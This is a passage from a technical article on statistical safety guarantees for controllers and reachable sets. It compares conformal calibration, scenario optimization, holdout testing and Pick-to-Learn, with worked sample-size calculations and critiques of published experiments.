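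The adjustment changed the volume of the sets only slightly. The original sets had an average volume of 19.5, and the adjusted ones ranged from 19.1 to 19.7 in the smaller test and from 19.4 to 19.6 in the larger. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the holdout test is usually the better choice for getting a tight bound, and that conformal prediction is useful for repairing a poor reachable set.

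The comparison holds conformal prediction to a stronger claim than the holdout test makes. If the engineer discards all k samples outside the set and moves the threshold to the worst remaining sample, the adjusted set lies inside the original, so a bound on what falls outside the adjusted set also covers the original. An engineer who needs a bound only for the original set can use the count of samples outside it, without the extra conservatism that the stronger claim requires.

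The union bound may also be too conservative for the adjusted set. In the earlier example with two runs and β = 0.1, there are three possible counts, so a union bound allows for a failure probability of up to 30 per cent if the engineer doesn't divide β. The actual figure was 15 per cent, and it never exceeds about 17 per cent for any controller with continuous scores. A sharper analysis could therefore justify a smaller correction, but some correction would still be necessary. The engineer needs no correction if she chooses r before she looks at the scores.

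### Choosing the set by its count

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds only if the set was fixed before the test. To find the largest set that is at least 99.99 per cent safe, Lin and Bansal compare the counts of unsafe states at different levels ℓ and keep a level whose bound meets the target. They may pick a level that passed only by chance, like an engineer who tries ten networks and keeps whichever passes.

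Vincent and colleagues illustrate the danger with 100 identical policies. Each gets its own batch of runs and its own bound, and the engineer keeps the policy with the lowest bound. Because the policies are identical, she is only selecting the luckiest batch. If each bound is wrong with probability exactly 5 per cent, the lowest one is wrong with probability 1−0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. For m policies tested on separate runs, Vincent and colleagues lower each bound's probability of being wrong from β to 1−(1−β)^{1/m}, which is very close to β/m when β is small. Using β/m also works when the candidates share test samples, as overlapping level sets might.

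This correction hardly matters for Lin and Bansal's numbers. Suppose they compared 1,000 levels, all listed in advance. With β = 10⁻¹⁶ at each level, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 10⁻¹³. Keeping the overall probability at 10⁻¹⁶ would require β = 10⁻¹⁹ at each level, which would raise the bound for 731 unsafe states in 3,684,118 from 0.0265 to 0.0272 per cent. Their certified volumes are therefore unlikely to change much. The correction matters more for an engineer who works with β = 0.05 and a few hundred runs.

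She can also choose the level on one batch of samples and test the chosen set on a fresh batch. The second test can then use all of β, however many levels she tried on the first batch, and she doesn't have to list them in advance.

A third option is to set the level from the same samples used to verify it, without dividing β, which works if the engineer first fixes the number r of unsafe states to tolerate. She draws N states from the whole region, simulates each one, and sorts the unsafe ones by the network's value. She then places the cut-off at the (r+1)th highest of these values and keeps the states above it. This is conformal calibration with a score equal to the network's value for an unsafe state and minus infinity for a safe one. If B(r;N,ε) ≤ β, then with confidence 1−β a new state is both unsafe and inside the set with probability at most ε. This bound applies to the whole region,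 so she divides it by the set's share of the region to bound the unsafe fraction of the set. If the set fills 80 per cent of the region, a bound of 0.008 per cent on the region gives 0.01 per cent on the set.

*ConDR* (2026), a later method for training reachability networks, fixes the rank in this way. It takes the conformal bound from Lin and Bansal but applies it to the network's error in satisfying the reachability equations. It ranks the errors at 200,000 sampled pairs of time and state from smallest to largest and uses the error at rank 198,137 as its limit. This leaves 1,863 errors ranked above the limit, the most that the binomial tail permits at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit holds on at least 99 per cent of the sampling distribution. *ConDR* then shifts the boundary of the tube to allow for errors up to that limit. It doesn't call the result a formal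 certificate, because the theorem behind the shift requires the limit to hold at every state, and sampling can't show that.

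## How many samples each guarantee needs

*ConDR* can rank 200,000 errors because each one is quick to compute. A hospital that has to record people walking through a room may collect only a few hundred walks in a month, so its engineer needs to know how many walks each guarantee requires.

### One table for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶

The smallest sample size that gives a PAC guarantee is the smallest N with B(m;N,ε) ≤ β, where m = r+d−1. A marginal guarantee requires (r+d)/(N+1) ≤ ε, or equivalently N ≥ (r+d)/ε − 1. A computer can find the exact PAC sample sizes quickly, but explicit formulas show more clearly how they grow.

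The formula (2/ε)(ln(1/β)+d) for convex designs is always sufficient, and O'Sullivan and colleagues use the same formula for a conformal threshold, with r in place of d. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, reduce the factor 2 to about 1.58. They multiply the i-th term of the binomial tail by a^(m−i), which is at least 1 for any a ≥ 1, and then extend the sum to all N+1 terms. The binomial theorem gives

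$$B(m;N,\varepsilon)\;\le\;a^{m}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{a}+1-\varepsilon\Big)^{N}.$$

Setting a to Euler's number e leads to the condition N ≥ (1.58/ε)(ln(1/β)+m).

| Design | Marginal guarantee, exact N | PAC guarantee, exact N | PAC, formula with 2/ε | PAC, formula with 1.58/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold, r = 0 | 99 | 1,375 | 2,764 | 2,186 |
| Conformal threshold, r = 10 | 1,099 | 3,431 | 4,764 | 3,768 |
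| Convex design, d = 10, no discards | 999 | 3,260 | 4,764 | 3,610 |
| Convex design, d = 100, no discards | 9,999 | 15,464 | 22,764 | 17,848 |

For ten variables, the 2/ε formula requires 1,504 more runs than necessary. The extra runs hardly matter in a fast simulator, but they could take weeks on hardware.

### What makes the numbers grow

Alamo and colleagues also prove that it is enough to have

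$$N\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(m+\ln\frac1\beta+\sqrt{2m\ln\frac1\beta}\Big).$$

For d = 100 this gives 16,512, within 7 per cent of the exact value. The formula can be read as a condition on Nε, the expected number of violations in N runs of a design whose violation probability is exactly ε. Nε must exceed m by enough to make m or fewer violations very unlikely, and the logarithm and square-root terms give the size of that excess.

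Since only Nε matters, dividing ε by ten multiplies N by almost exactly ten. For ten variables, N rises from 3,260 to about 32,700.

Lowering β increases the required number of samples N by a smaller percentage when m is larger, because with many variables m already accounts for most of N. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ increases N by 50 per cent for a threshold with r = 0, by 28 per cent for ten variables and by 11 per cent for a hundred.

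Each discard requires as many extra runs as each added variable, since both add one to m. Going from one variable to ten takes about 209 extra runs per variable. From ten to a hundred, the average falls to 136, and it approaches 1/ε = 100 for very large designs. For discards, these figures apply to the cascade, and freely chosen discards require more runs when d is above one.

The table also shows that a PAC guarantee takes 14 times as many samples as a marginal one for a threshold with r = 0, but only 1.5 times as many for a hundred variables. In a fully supported program, the standard deviation of V is roughly its mean divided by √(r+d). With one variable and no discards, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so the mean has to be far below ε for a PAC guarantee. With a hundred variables, it is only a tenth of the mean, so the mean can be closer to ε.

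The smallest N in the table is rarely the best choice for testing a finished controller. A controller with a true violation probability of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, has only a 25 per cent chance of completing 1,375 runs without a violation. If the engineer instead runs it 3,431 times and accepts up to ten violations, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing, and a controller with V above 1 per cent still has at most a one-in-a-million chance.

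Alamo and colleagues give an extreme example in which a zero-violation rule almost always rejects designs that meet the target. The target is a violation probability V of at most 10 per cent, and the best possible design has V = 7.4 per cent. An algorithm proposes designs one after another, tests each on fresh samples, and accepts only those with no violations. With their settings, the first test takes 116 samples, and even the best design passes it about once in 7,500 attempts. Later tests use more samples to limit the overall failure probability. By their bound, the chance that any of the first million proposals passes is below 2 per cent. They recommend allowing some violations in each test.

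### Samples that the table leaves out

The runs in the table are also used to choose the convex designs. A conformal threshold needs more data than the table shows, because those runs only set the threshold and the walks used to train the forecasting network must be added. If training took 5,000 walks, the total for r = 0 is 6,375.

Calibration walks may be much harder to collect than training walks, because they have to come from the room where the robot will work. The engineer can train on simulated walks or on recordings from another building.

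Testing more than one controller also increases the number of runs needed. If the engineer doesn't know how many controllers she will try, she can give the k-th attempt a share of β proportional to 1/k², so that the shares add up to at most β. In the zero-violation version of this scheme that Alamo and colleagues discuss, the k-th test needs (1/ε)ln(π²k²/(6β)) fresh runs. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is 1,432 runs for the first controller and 1,892 for the tenth. She can't reuse runs from earlier tests, because she may have changed the controller in response to them.

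A list of candidate controllers fixed before sampling needs far fewer runs, because all the candidates can share the same ones. Even with a million controllers on the list, 2,750 runs are enough to certify every one that completes them without a violation.

Guaranteeing each condition separately multiplies the number of samples needed. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in aircraft design, where engineers want an error limit for each region of an aircraft but have few expensive simulations of any one region. Because V varies so much between small calibration sets, they change the quantile used for calibration so that the guarantee applies to a single predictor.

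The correction can't make up for missing samples. If the robot's room had 20 zones, each with its own radius, the engineer would need 1,375 walks through each zone for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. For all 20 guarantees to hold together, she would divide β by 20 and need 1,673 walks per zone. With only 99 walks in a zone, she can use the largest error as the radius, but at β = 10⁻⁶ the bound on V is 13 per cent.

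### Whether conformal calibration needs more samples

Dietrich and colleagues (2026) compare the methods and conclude that conformal prediction needs more i.i.d. data for a PAC guarantee than scenario optimization or a holdout test does. For a threshold on a fixed score, this conclusion conflicts with the equivalence that O'Sullivan and colleagues proved.

In two experiments on the Duffing oscillator, Dietrich and colleagues kept the shape of the ellipsoid they had fitted to 1,500 end states and used new samples to reset its size. They set β to 10⁻⁹ and used 0.05 for both the nominal conformal level α and the scenario program's risk level ε.

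With 1,047 samples, discarding six scenarios from the scenario program reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 0.2, while conformal calibration reduced it by 3.2. With 72,347 samples and 3,231 scenarios discarded, the two methods gave nearly identical sets, each about 2.6 smaller in volume than the original. The paper interprets this as a sign that conformal prediction needs a large sample to match the scenario program.

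Recomputing the binomial tails leads to a different explanation.

| Samples | Scores above the conformal threshold at α = 0.05 | Confidence that its V ≤ 0.05 | Discards in the scenario program | Most discards the exact tail allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047 | 51 | 54% | 6 | 15 |
| 72,347 | 3,616 | 50% | 3,231 | about 3,270 |

In both experiments, the confidence that V ≤ 5 per cent was about one half for the conformal sets and at least 1−10⁻⁹ for the scenario sets. In the smaller experiment, conformal calibration gave a much smaller ellipsoid because it left 51 samples outside, compared with six for the scenario program. In the larger one, it left out 385 more samples than the scenario program, but this was only about half a per cent of the total, so the ellipsoids looked alike.

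The sample sizes come from a rule with a different purpose, which is to keep coverage within a chosen distance of 1−α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the rule in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For everyday use they suggest about 1,000 calibration samples, which at α = 0.1 typically gives coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. Dietrich and colleagues used the accompanying code with a distance of 5 percentage points for the smaller experiment and half a point for the larger. At β = 10⁻⁹, the resulting thresholds have PAC guarantees of V ≤ 10 per cent and V ≤ 5.5 per cent respectively, while the scenario program had to meet V ≤ 5 per cent.

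The six discards come from an explicit formula that is more cautious than the exact tail. For one variable it allows

$$r\;\le\;\varepsilon N-\sqrt{2\varepsilon N\ln(1/\beta)},$$

which is 5.77 for N = 1,047, reported as 6. Rounding up goes beyond what the formula permits, but it does no harm here, because the exact failure probability is 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ even for 15 discards. At 16 it rises to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high.

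The gap disappears once the engineer lowers α to match the number of discards. With α = 16/1048, or 1.53 per cent, the conformal threshold is the 16th-largest score, which is also the scenario program's threshold after 15 discards. Both methods then give the same ellipsoid with the same confidence from the same 1,047 samples. To match six discards, she sets α to 7/1048, though 701 samples would have been enough for six discards. Both methods need at least 405 samples to give a finite threshold at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

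Collecting more samples allows a smaller set at a given ε, and it helps both methods equally. The maximum share of samples that may lie outside a set meant to have V ≤ 5 per cent rises from 1.4 per cent with 1,047 samples to about 4.5 per cent with 72,347.

Whether a holdout test or conformal calibration suits her better depends on whether she wants to change the ellipsoid. In the tests reported earlier, about a third of a per cent of samples fell outside it, which would be three or four out of 1,047. With that count, a holdout test would bound V at about 3 per cent without changing the ellipsoid. Conformal calibration could confirm V ≤ 5 per cent with no more samples. With r = 15 fixed in advance, the threshold would define a smaller set inside the original ellipsoid, so its guarantee would cover both sets.

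### Why the matching conditions have no useful solution

Dietrich and colleagues also tried to find a sample size S and a risk level ε at which both methods give the same guarantee with α = ε. In their Proposition 1, the conformal threshold at α = ε must satisfy V ≤ ε with confidence 1−β and leave as many samples outside as the explicit discard formula allows. Theorem 5 then states that the two reachable sets are identical.

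At α = ε, about εS scores lie above the conformal threshold, while the formula allows fewer by √(2εS ln(1/β)). The two numbers can agree only if this reduction is less than one sample. The algebra in the proof leads to

$$1-\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\varepsilon S\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

Since the left side is less than 1, εS must be less than 1/(2 ln(1/β)), which is 0.024 for β = 10⁻⁹. A finite conformal threshold requires (S+1)ε ≥ 1. No S satisfies both conditions unless β exceeds e^(−1/2), about 0.61. For any useful β, the threshold is therefore infinite and the reachable set contains every state. The corresponding number of discards would be −1.

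The two conditions have no finite solution, so better software wouldn't help. Dietrich and colleagues attribute the difficulty of solving them to numerical instability, and ran their experiments with large samples instead. The conclusion of Theorem 5 still holds, with no special sample size, if r is fixed in advance, α is (r+1)/(S+1), and ε comes from the binomial tail.

### Holdout against wait-and-judge on 3,000 samples

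How many samples a separate test requires is easier to judge from Dietrich and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which gave each method the same 3,000 samples. They estimated reachable sets with radial basis functions, smooth bumps whose sum must exceed a fixed level at every design sample. Making the bumps as narrow as possible is a nonconvex optimization problem.

They used two bumps for the Duffing oscillator and three for a quadrotor model with six state variables. In the holdout method, they fitted the set to some of the samples and tested it on the rest. In wait-and-judge, they fitted it to all 3,000 samples and bounded V from the number of support scenarios, using a version of the theory for nonconvex problems. The table gives the bounds on V at β = 10⁻⁹ for most of the splits they tried.

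| Samples for design | Samples for testing | Bound for the oscillator | Bound for the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 3,000 (wait-and-judge) | 0 | 3.5% | 5.1% |

The best holdout bounds are at most about half the wait-and-judge bounds, for sets of nearly the same size. On the oscillator, the volume proxy was 1.54 with an even split and 1.55 with all the samples. On the quadrotor, it was 27.74 with the best split and 27.80 with wait-and-judge.

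The difference in computing time was larger still. For the oscillator, a holdout run took 10 to 15 seconds and wait-and-judge took about 22 minutes. For the quadrotor, holdout took 35 to 50 seconds and wait-and-judge about 5.5 hours. To find the support scenarios, wait-and-judge has to solve the optimization another 3,000 times, leaving out a different sample each time. Dietrich and colleagues didn't attempt wait-and-judge for their reachable tube.

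The split matters because a larger design set usually gives a safer reachable set, while a larger test set gives a tighter bound on that set's violation probability. The bounds for the oscillator imply about 13 violations in 2,000 tests after designing with 1,000 samples, and two in 1,500 after designing with 1,500. Moving another 500 samples from testing to design left one violation in 1,000 tests. The observed rate barely changed, but the bound rose because the test set was smaller. With 100 test samples, the bound would have been at least 18.7 per cent even with no violations.

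For the quadrotor, the bounds imply seven violations in 2,000 tests after designing with 1,000 samples and eight in 1,500 after designing with 1,500. The difference is probably due to chance, so the best split was probably partly due to luck. Dietrich and colleagues tried nine splits for each system, so anyone who reports only the lowest bound should divide β by nine. This raises the bounds from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent for the oscillator and from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent for the quadrotor, still far below those from wait-and-judge.

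### When to hold samples back

A holdout test works well when the design is hard to analyse and samples are quick to produce. If the simulator can supply new samples in seconds, the engineer can use all her existing data for the design and then draw a separate test set.

The advantage over wait-and-judge doesn't extend to convex programs with few variables. If the bump widths had been the variables of a convex program, the binomial tail would have given bounds of 0.8 per cent for the oscillator and 0.9 per cent for the quadrotor from the same 3,000 samples. A test on 1,500 samples can't give a bound below 1.4 per cent at β = 10⁻⁹, even with no violations.

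For a fully supported design with ten variables, 3,260 runs guarantee V ≤ 1 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶ without a separate test. If the engineer designs with 1,885 of these runs and tests on the other 1,375, a single violation makes the test fail. The design only just satisfies its own samples, so V averages 0.5 per cent and the chance of passing is 0.4 per cent. She could improve the odds by widening the margins before the test, but she would have to give up floor space that the scenario design could keep.

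Splitting data into design and test sets is harder to justify when data are scarce. Dietrich and colleagues call data availability the greatest limitation of the holdout method. To beat the wait-and-judge bounds in their experiments, a holdout test would need at least 582 samples for the oscillator and 396 for the quadrotor, even if it found no violations. An engineer with 3,000 recorded flights can set aside that many, but doing so with only 500 would weaken the design.

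If the hospital has only 300 recorded runs for setting the robot's three margins, using all of them in the scenario program gives V ≤ 6.2 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶. Designing with 150 and testing on the other 150 gives a bound of 8.8 per cent at best, when no test run violates the constraint, and the chance of that is only 12 per cent if the program is fully supported. There is no such convex program for the network that steers the robot, but Pick-to-Learn, a method that trains and certifies a model on the same data, can avoid the split there.

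With so few runs, the choice of β may matter more than the choice of method. At β = 0.01, using all 300 runs gives a bound of 2.8 per cent, and a test on 150 runs with no violations gives 3.0 per cent. Setting β to one in a million adds little time when runs take milliseconds, but here it more than doubles the risk bound the engineer has to report.

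## Designing and certifying from the same data when the problem is not convex

A small steering network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has about 5,000 weights. Suppose the engineer trains it until the robot keeps its distance in every recorded run. If she treated each weight as a decision variable, she would need about 500,000 runs to bring the convex bound d/(N+1) on the average violation probability down to 1 per cent. With 3,000 runs, the bound would exceed 100 per cent.

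The bound doesn't apply to the engineer's network anyway, because without convexity a design can have more support scenarios than variables. In the corridor example, every blocked stretch was a support scenario for a single stopping point. The theory for nonconvex designs therefore bounds V using the number of recorded runs the network depends on, which she observes after training, instead of the number of weights. A network with 5,000 weights may depend on thirty of the runs or on all of them.

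### Bounding V from the size of the support

Garatti and Campi developed this theory in *Non-convex scenario optimization*. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, restate its conditions. The samples must be i.i.d., and the rule that turns them into a design must work for samples of any size and behave as follows:

- The order of the scenarios makes no difference.
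- Adding scenarios that the current design satisfies leaves the design unchanged.
- Adding scenarios of which the design violates at least one changes the design.

A support list is a group of scenarios that reproduces the design by itself and from which none can be dropped without changing it. Let k be the size of the smallest such list. For k below N, the risk level ε(k) is the only ε between 0 and 1 that solves

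$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\binom{j}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{j-k},$$

while ε(N) = 1. Then P{V ≤ ε(k)} ≥ 1−β for any distribution. The formula is nearly the same as in wait-and-judge, but the theorem requires neither convexity nor non-degeneracy.

A counting argument explains the formula when each design has only one support list. Let E_k be an average over draws of k scenarios that counts a draw as zero unless the design built from it needs all k. A group of k among m scenarios supports the design if the design needs the whole group and satisfies the other m−k. Exactly one group does so, which gives

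$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}E_k\big[(1-V)^{m-k}\big]=1\qquad\text{for every } m.$$

We add up these equations for m = 0, …, N−1, each with weight β/N, so that the right-hand sides total β. The probability that the bound fails is the same kind of sum for m = N, restricted to cases where V > ε(k). In those cases, the choice of ε(k) makes each term for m = N no larger than the weighted terms for the smaller samples combined, so the probability of failure is at most β.

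Binomial probabilities make the formula easier to compute. The risk level ε(k) is the value of ε at which

$$N\varepsilon\binom{N}{k}\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\beta\,\big[1-B(k;N,\varepsilon)\big].$$

For N = 3,000, k = 30 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 2.4 per cent. Thirty violations in 3,000 fresh runs would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 2.2 per cent, so using the runs twice loosens the bound only slightly. Keeping only the first term of the sum, j = k, amounts to adding up the failure probabilities of all possible groups and gives a looser bound of 6.1 per cent.

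Finding the smallest support list may be hard, but any group of scenarios that reproduces the design gives a valid bound, because ε(k) increases with k. The larger obstacle is the requirement that adding a scenario that the design already satisfies must leave the design unchanged. Ordinary network training doesn't meet this requirement, because an extra run shifts the weights slightly even if the robot already kept its distance in that run.

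### How Pick-to-Learn makes training fit the theory

Pick-to-Learn puts a loop around the training procedure so that the conditions hold whatever the procedure is. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, adapt it to control problems from an earlier version for machine learning. The engineer supplies N samples, a training procedure, a requirement that each sample either passes or fails, and a measure of how badly it fails. The algorithm then has four steps:

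1. Start with an empty training set T and an initial design that doesn't depend on the N samples.
2. Test the current design on every sample outside T, and stop if they all pass.
3. Otherwise, move the sample with the worst failure into T.
4. Train a new design on T alone and return to step 2.

If the loop ends with k samples in T, then V ≤ ε(k) with confidence 1−β, by the same formula as above.

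The proof compares a run of the algorithm on all the data with a run after deleting some samples that never entered T. In every round, the worst failure is still in the data, so the algorithm picks the same samples in the same order. It also stops at the same point, because the remaining samples outside T passed before and pass again. The final T is therefore a compression set for the design, even if the training procedure inside the loop is opaque or finds a poor optimum. The final design may fail some of the samples in T, since the bound already counts all of them.

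The Pick-to-Learn bound loosens as the algorithm picks more samples. Suppose the hospital has 300 recorded runs and the engineer starts from a network trained in simulation. At β = 10⁻⁶, Pick-to-Learn gives a bound of 8.7 per cent after four picks and 12.4 per cent after ten. A test on 150 of the runs gives 8.8 per cent at best. Pick-to-Learn improves on that best case only if it stops after at most four picks, although its network can draw on all 300 runs.

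The repeated training also takes time. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that early rounds are quick because T is small, and each round can start from the previous network's weights. The algorithm can add several samples per round with a similar guarantee.

A few runs with a jammed wheel might keep the loop going until T contains most of the data. An extension called P2L⁺ lets the engineer stop earlier, for example after a fixed number of rounds. She then adds the number of samples outside T that still fail to the size of T before looking up the risk. To compare all possible stopping times and keep the best, she divides β by N, which raises the bound only slightly.

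### Why the confidence doesn't apply to each count separately

Pick-to-Learn's confidence 1−β applies to the whole procedure, over all the sample sets that might have been drawn. It may not hold among only the sample sets that produce a particular support count, a limit on conditional guarantees that Garatti and Campi identified in 2023. An engineer whose run stops without a single pick therefore can't conclude that the bound ε(0) holds with confidence 1−β among runs like hers.

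A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a fraction v of runs take place on a wet floor. The initial network always fails on a wet floor and never on a dry one, and training on a single wet run eliminates the failures. If the sample contains a wet run, the algorithm makes one pick and V is zero. If it contains none, the algorithm stops at once and V equals v.

With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound for zero picks is 1.65 per cent. If v is 2 per cent, this bound is wrong every time the algorithm makes no picks. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because 1,000 dry runs in a row occur in only about two of every billion sample sets. But zero picks has a positive probability for any v below 1, so no bound below 100 per cent can hold for every distribution once we condition on zero picks. To say more about the sample sets that produce a given count, the engineer needs to know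 something about how likely that count was.

### Pick-to-Learn in control experiments

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal calibration and a holdout test on the Duffing oscillator. They drew 2,000 end states, used 200 to build an initial reachable set, and ran Pick-to-Learn on the other 1,800 with β = 0.01. Each set was the region where a polynomial fitted to the training points stays below a cut-off, so its shape could follow the data closely. Over 20,000 repetitions, the bound on the probability of an end state landing outside the set averaged 3.4 per cent, which corresponds to about 36 picks.

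The two competing methods used part of the 2,000 states to fit the shape and the rest to calibrate or test it. Paccagnan and colleagues tried nine splits for each. They matched the conformal bound to Pick-to-Learn's as closely as possible from above, required the holdout bound to be no higher, and kept the smallest set that qualified. They didn't divide β by nine for the conformal method, which gave it a slight advantage. Typical sets had these areas:

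| Method | Area of a typical set |
|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.362 |
| Holdout test | 0.406 |
| Conformal calibration | 0.410 |

Pick-to-Learn's sets were 11 to 12 per cent smaller and missed fewer new end states. This is good evidence that reusing the data can improve the shape of a set, but it doesn't show which method gives the lowest bound on V. In the experiments of Dietrich and colleagues, the holdout test gave a lower bound than wait-and-judge.

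In a second experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with a PAC-Bayes method, which starts from a prior distribution over controllers and penalises moving away from it. The system had one state variable, the controller had two adjustable parameters, and the cost of a run had to stay below 4. With 128 samples and β = 0.01, the bound on the probability of exceeding this limit averaged 29.4 per cent for Pick-to-Learn and 35.3 per cent for PAC-Bayes. The actual probabilities averaged 16.4 and 17.9 per cent, respectively.

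They report no holdout test for this system, though one might have given a tighter bound. Suppose 16 samples were enough to find an equally good controller, which is plausible for two parameters. Testing it on the other 112 would typically reveal about 18 violations, which would give a bound of about 26 per cent.

Pick-to-Learn was also tested on a neural controller for two robots that must pass through a narrow opening without colliding. Only the robots' starting positions were random. The study that introduced this benchmark gave no risk bounds, probably because PAC-Bayes would have required too much computation. Pick-to-Learn did produce bounds, which shows that it is practical for a neural network, but there were no others to compare them with.

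In another experiment, a simulated drone with six state variables had to reach a target within 64 time steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. The usual method, called abstraction, builds a set of simplified models that contains the true system with high probability and designs a controller for the worst model in the set. Pick-to-Learn trained its controllers the same way but didn't need the set to contain the true system, so the set could be much smaller. With 50 recorded gust sequences and β = 0.008, it guaranteed a success probability of just over 64 per cent on average, compared with 38 per cent for abstraction alone. Both figures are low for a safety requirement, but even 50 test flights without a failure would guarantee only about 91 per cent.

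Paccagnan and colleagues designed controllers for linear systems with uncertain parameters, using 10,000 sampled parameter sets. The standard convex method searches for a single energy-like function that proves stability for every sampled system. As they widened the range of uncertainty, this method eventually failed to find a controller. Pick-to-Learn allowed a separate function for each picked system and still found controllers that performed well. The resulting problem isn't convex, so the solver may return a poor local solution, but the guarantee covers whatever controller it returns.

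### Certifying a property that the design didn't impose

Once the network is trained to keep the robot at least 30 cm from obstacles, the hospital may also want to know how often the robot comes within 50 cm or takes too long to cross the room. The training didn't impose these requirements, so the robot may violate them in many of the training runs. Those violations can't be counted as though the runs were new data, because the same runs were used to train the network.

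Carè and colleagues correct for this by counting the scenarios in a support list for the original design, plus every other scenario that fails the new requirement. If the total is k, the probability that a new scenario fails the requirement is at most ε(k), with confidence 1−β.

The proof adds a counter to the design that records how many scenarios fail the new requirement. The original design rule must already meet the three conditions. Adding a scenario leaves both the design and the counter unchanged if the scenario meets the original and new requirements, and changes at least one of them otherwise. The design and counter together therefore also meet the conditions, so the theorem bounds the probability that a new scenario fails either requirement. The same bound applies to the probability of failing the new requirement, which can't be larger. P2L⁺ uses the same idea when it adds the remaining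 failures to the size of T.

In the first example from Carè and colleagues, an aircraft's sideways motion depends on seven uncertain parameters. They used 2,000 sampled parameter sets to design a controller with a guaranteed limit of 12.04 on a measure that combines deviation and control effort. Four scenarios supported the design, and at β = 10⁻⁷ the probability that a new aircraft would violate the design constraint was at most 1.53 per cent. They then considered a limit 20 per cent lower, 9.63. Another 71 scenarios failed a condition sufficient for this limit, so k was at most 75, and at most 6.94 per cent of new aircraft would exceed the lower limit.

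A post-design certificate is also useful when the real goal is hard to optimise. For an inverted pendulum, Carè and colleagues wanted to place the closed-loop poles, the numbers that determine how quickly and smoothly the pendulum settles, inside a chosen region. The poles depend on the controller in a complicated way, so they solved a linear program that brings the coefficients of a related polynomial close to a reference, then checked the poles themselves in each of the 2,000 scenarios. Eight scenarios supported the linear program's solution. The paper gives the total, including failures, as both 199 and 193, but this makes little difference to the upper bound, which is 13.9 per cent for 199 and 13.6 per cent for 193.

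An upper bound of 14 per cent does not show whether the controller is poor or the bound is loose. A lower bound can distinguish the two cases, but it requires non-degeneracy, which here means that with probability one each sample has exactly one support list. Under this condition, if the new requirement is stricter than the original, as with the lower cost limit, the observed total gives an interval that contains the failure probability with confidence 1−β. The interval's width shrinks roughly as 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor.

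If the new requirement isn't stricter, some of the failures in the total may violate only the original requirement. Carè and colleagues therefore subtract the upper bound on those failures, which lowers the confidence to 1−2β. For the pendulum, the combined lower bound was 6.71 per cent and the original requirement accounted for at most 1.64 per cent, so at least 5.07 per cent of pendulums have a pole outside the region. Collecting more data for the same controller wouldn't reduce the bound to 1 per cent.

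They next moved the region's boundary to accept slower controllers. At the loosest setting, the total fell to 14 and the upper bound to 2.17 per cent, but the permitted settling time was about 75 per cent longer. An engineer who plans to choose whichever of the four settings she prefers has to divide β by four. The same method bounds the whole distribution of the cost when a list of cost limits replaces the regions. Carè and colleagues did this for 100 limits, using β = 10⁻⁷ for each so that all the bounds held with confidence 1−10⁻⁵.

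### Optimising under a quantile constraint

Conformal Predictive Programming also handles nonconvex designs, but it needs a separate calibration set. Zhao, Yu and colleagues optimise the design on K training samples and calibrate it on L further samples (*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, 2024). In the training step, they replace the chance constraint with the requirement that the p-th smallest training score be at most zero, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉. With K = 500 and α = 0.05, the design must satisfy the constraint on at least 476 samples, and the optimiser can choose which of the remaining 24 to violate.

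A solver can't easily handle a constraint on a ranked list, so Zhao and colleagues offer two ways to write it:

- **Optimality conditions.** A quantile is the number that minimises a weighted sum of distances to the scores, with different weights for scores above and below it. This is a small linear program inside the main problem. They replace it by the equations that its solution must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These include products of variables that must equal zero, which makes the problem nonconvex even if it was convex before. The result is always feasible for the original quantile constraint but may be slightly too cautious.
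- **Yes-or-no variables.** Each sample gets a variable that is 1 if the design satisfies it and 0 if not, and these must add up to at least p. This form is exact, but such mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general.

Neither form was consistently faster. On a problem with one design variable and 500 training samples, the mixed-integer version took 0.3 seconds on average and the other took 15. On a robot motion problem with 70 samples, the mixed-integer version took 17 seconds on average and the other took 5. The mixed-integer solver reached its 100-second limit in 16 of 100 repetitions of the robot problem.

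Training uses the K samples, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with the score of a new sample. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute the scores of the L calibration samples and use them to set the conformal threshold C at level α. Their theorem guarantees that a new score is at most C with probability at least 1−α, averaged over draws of the calibration samples. It doesn't guarantee the same probability for a score of at most zero, which the chance constraint requires.

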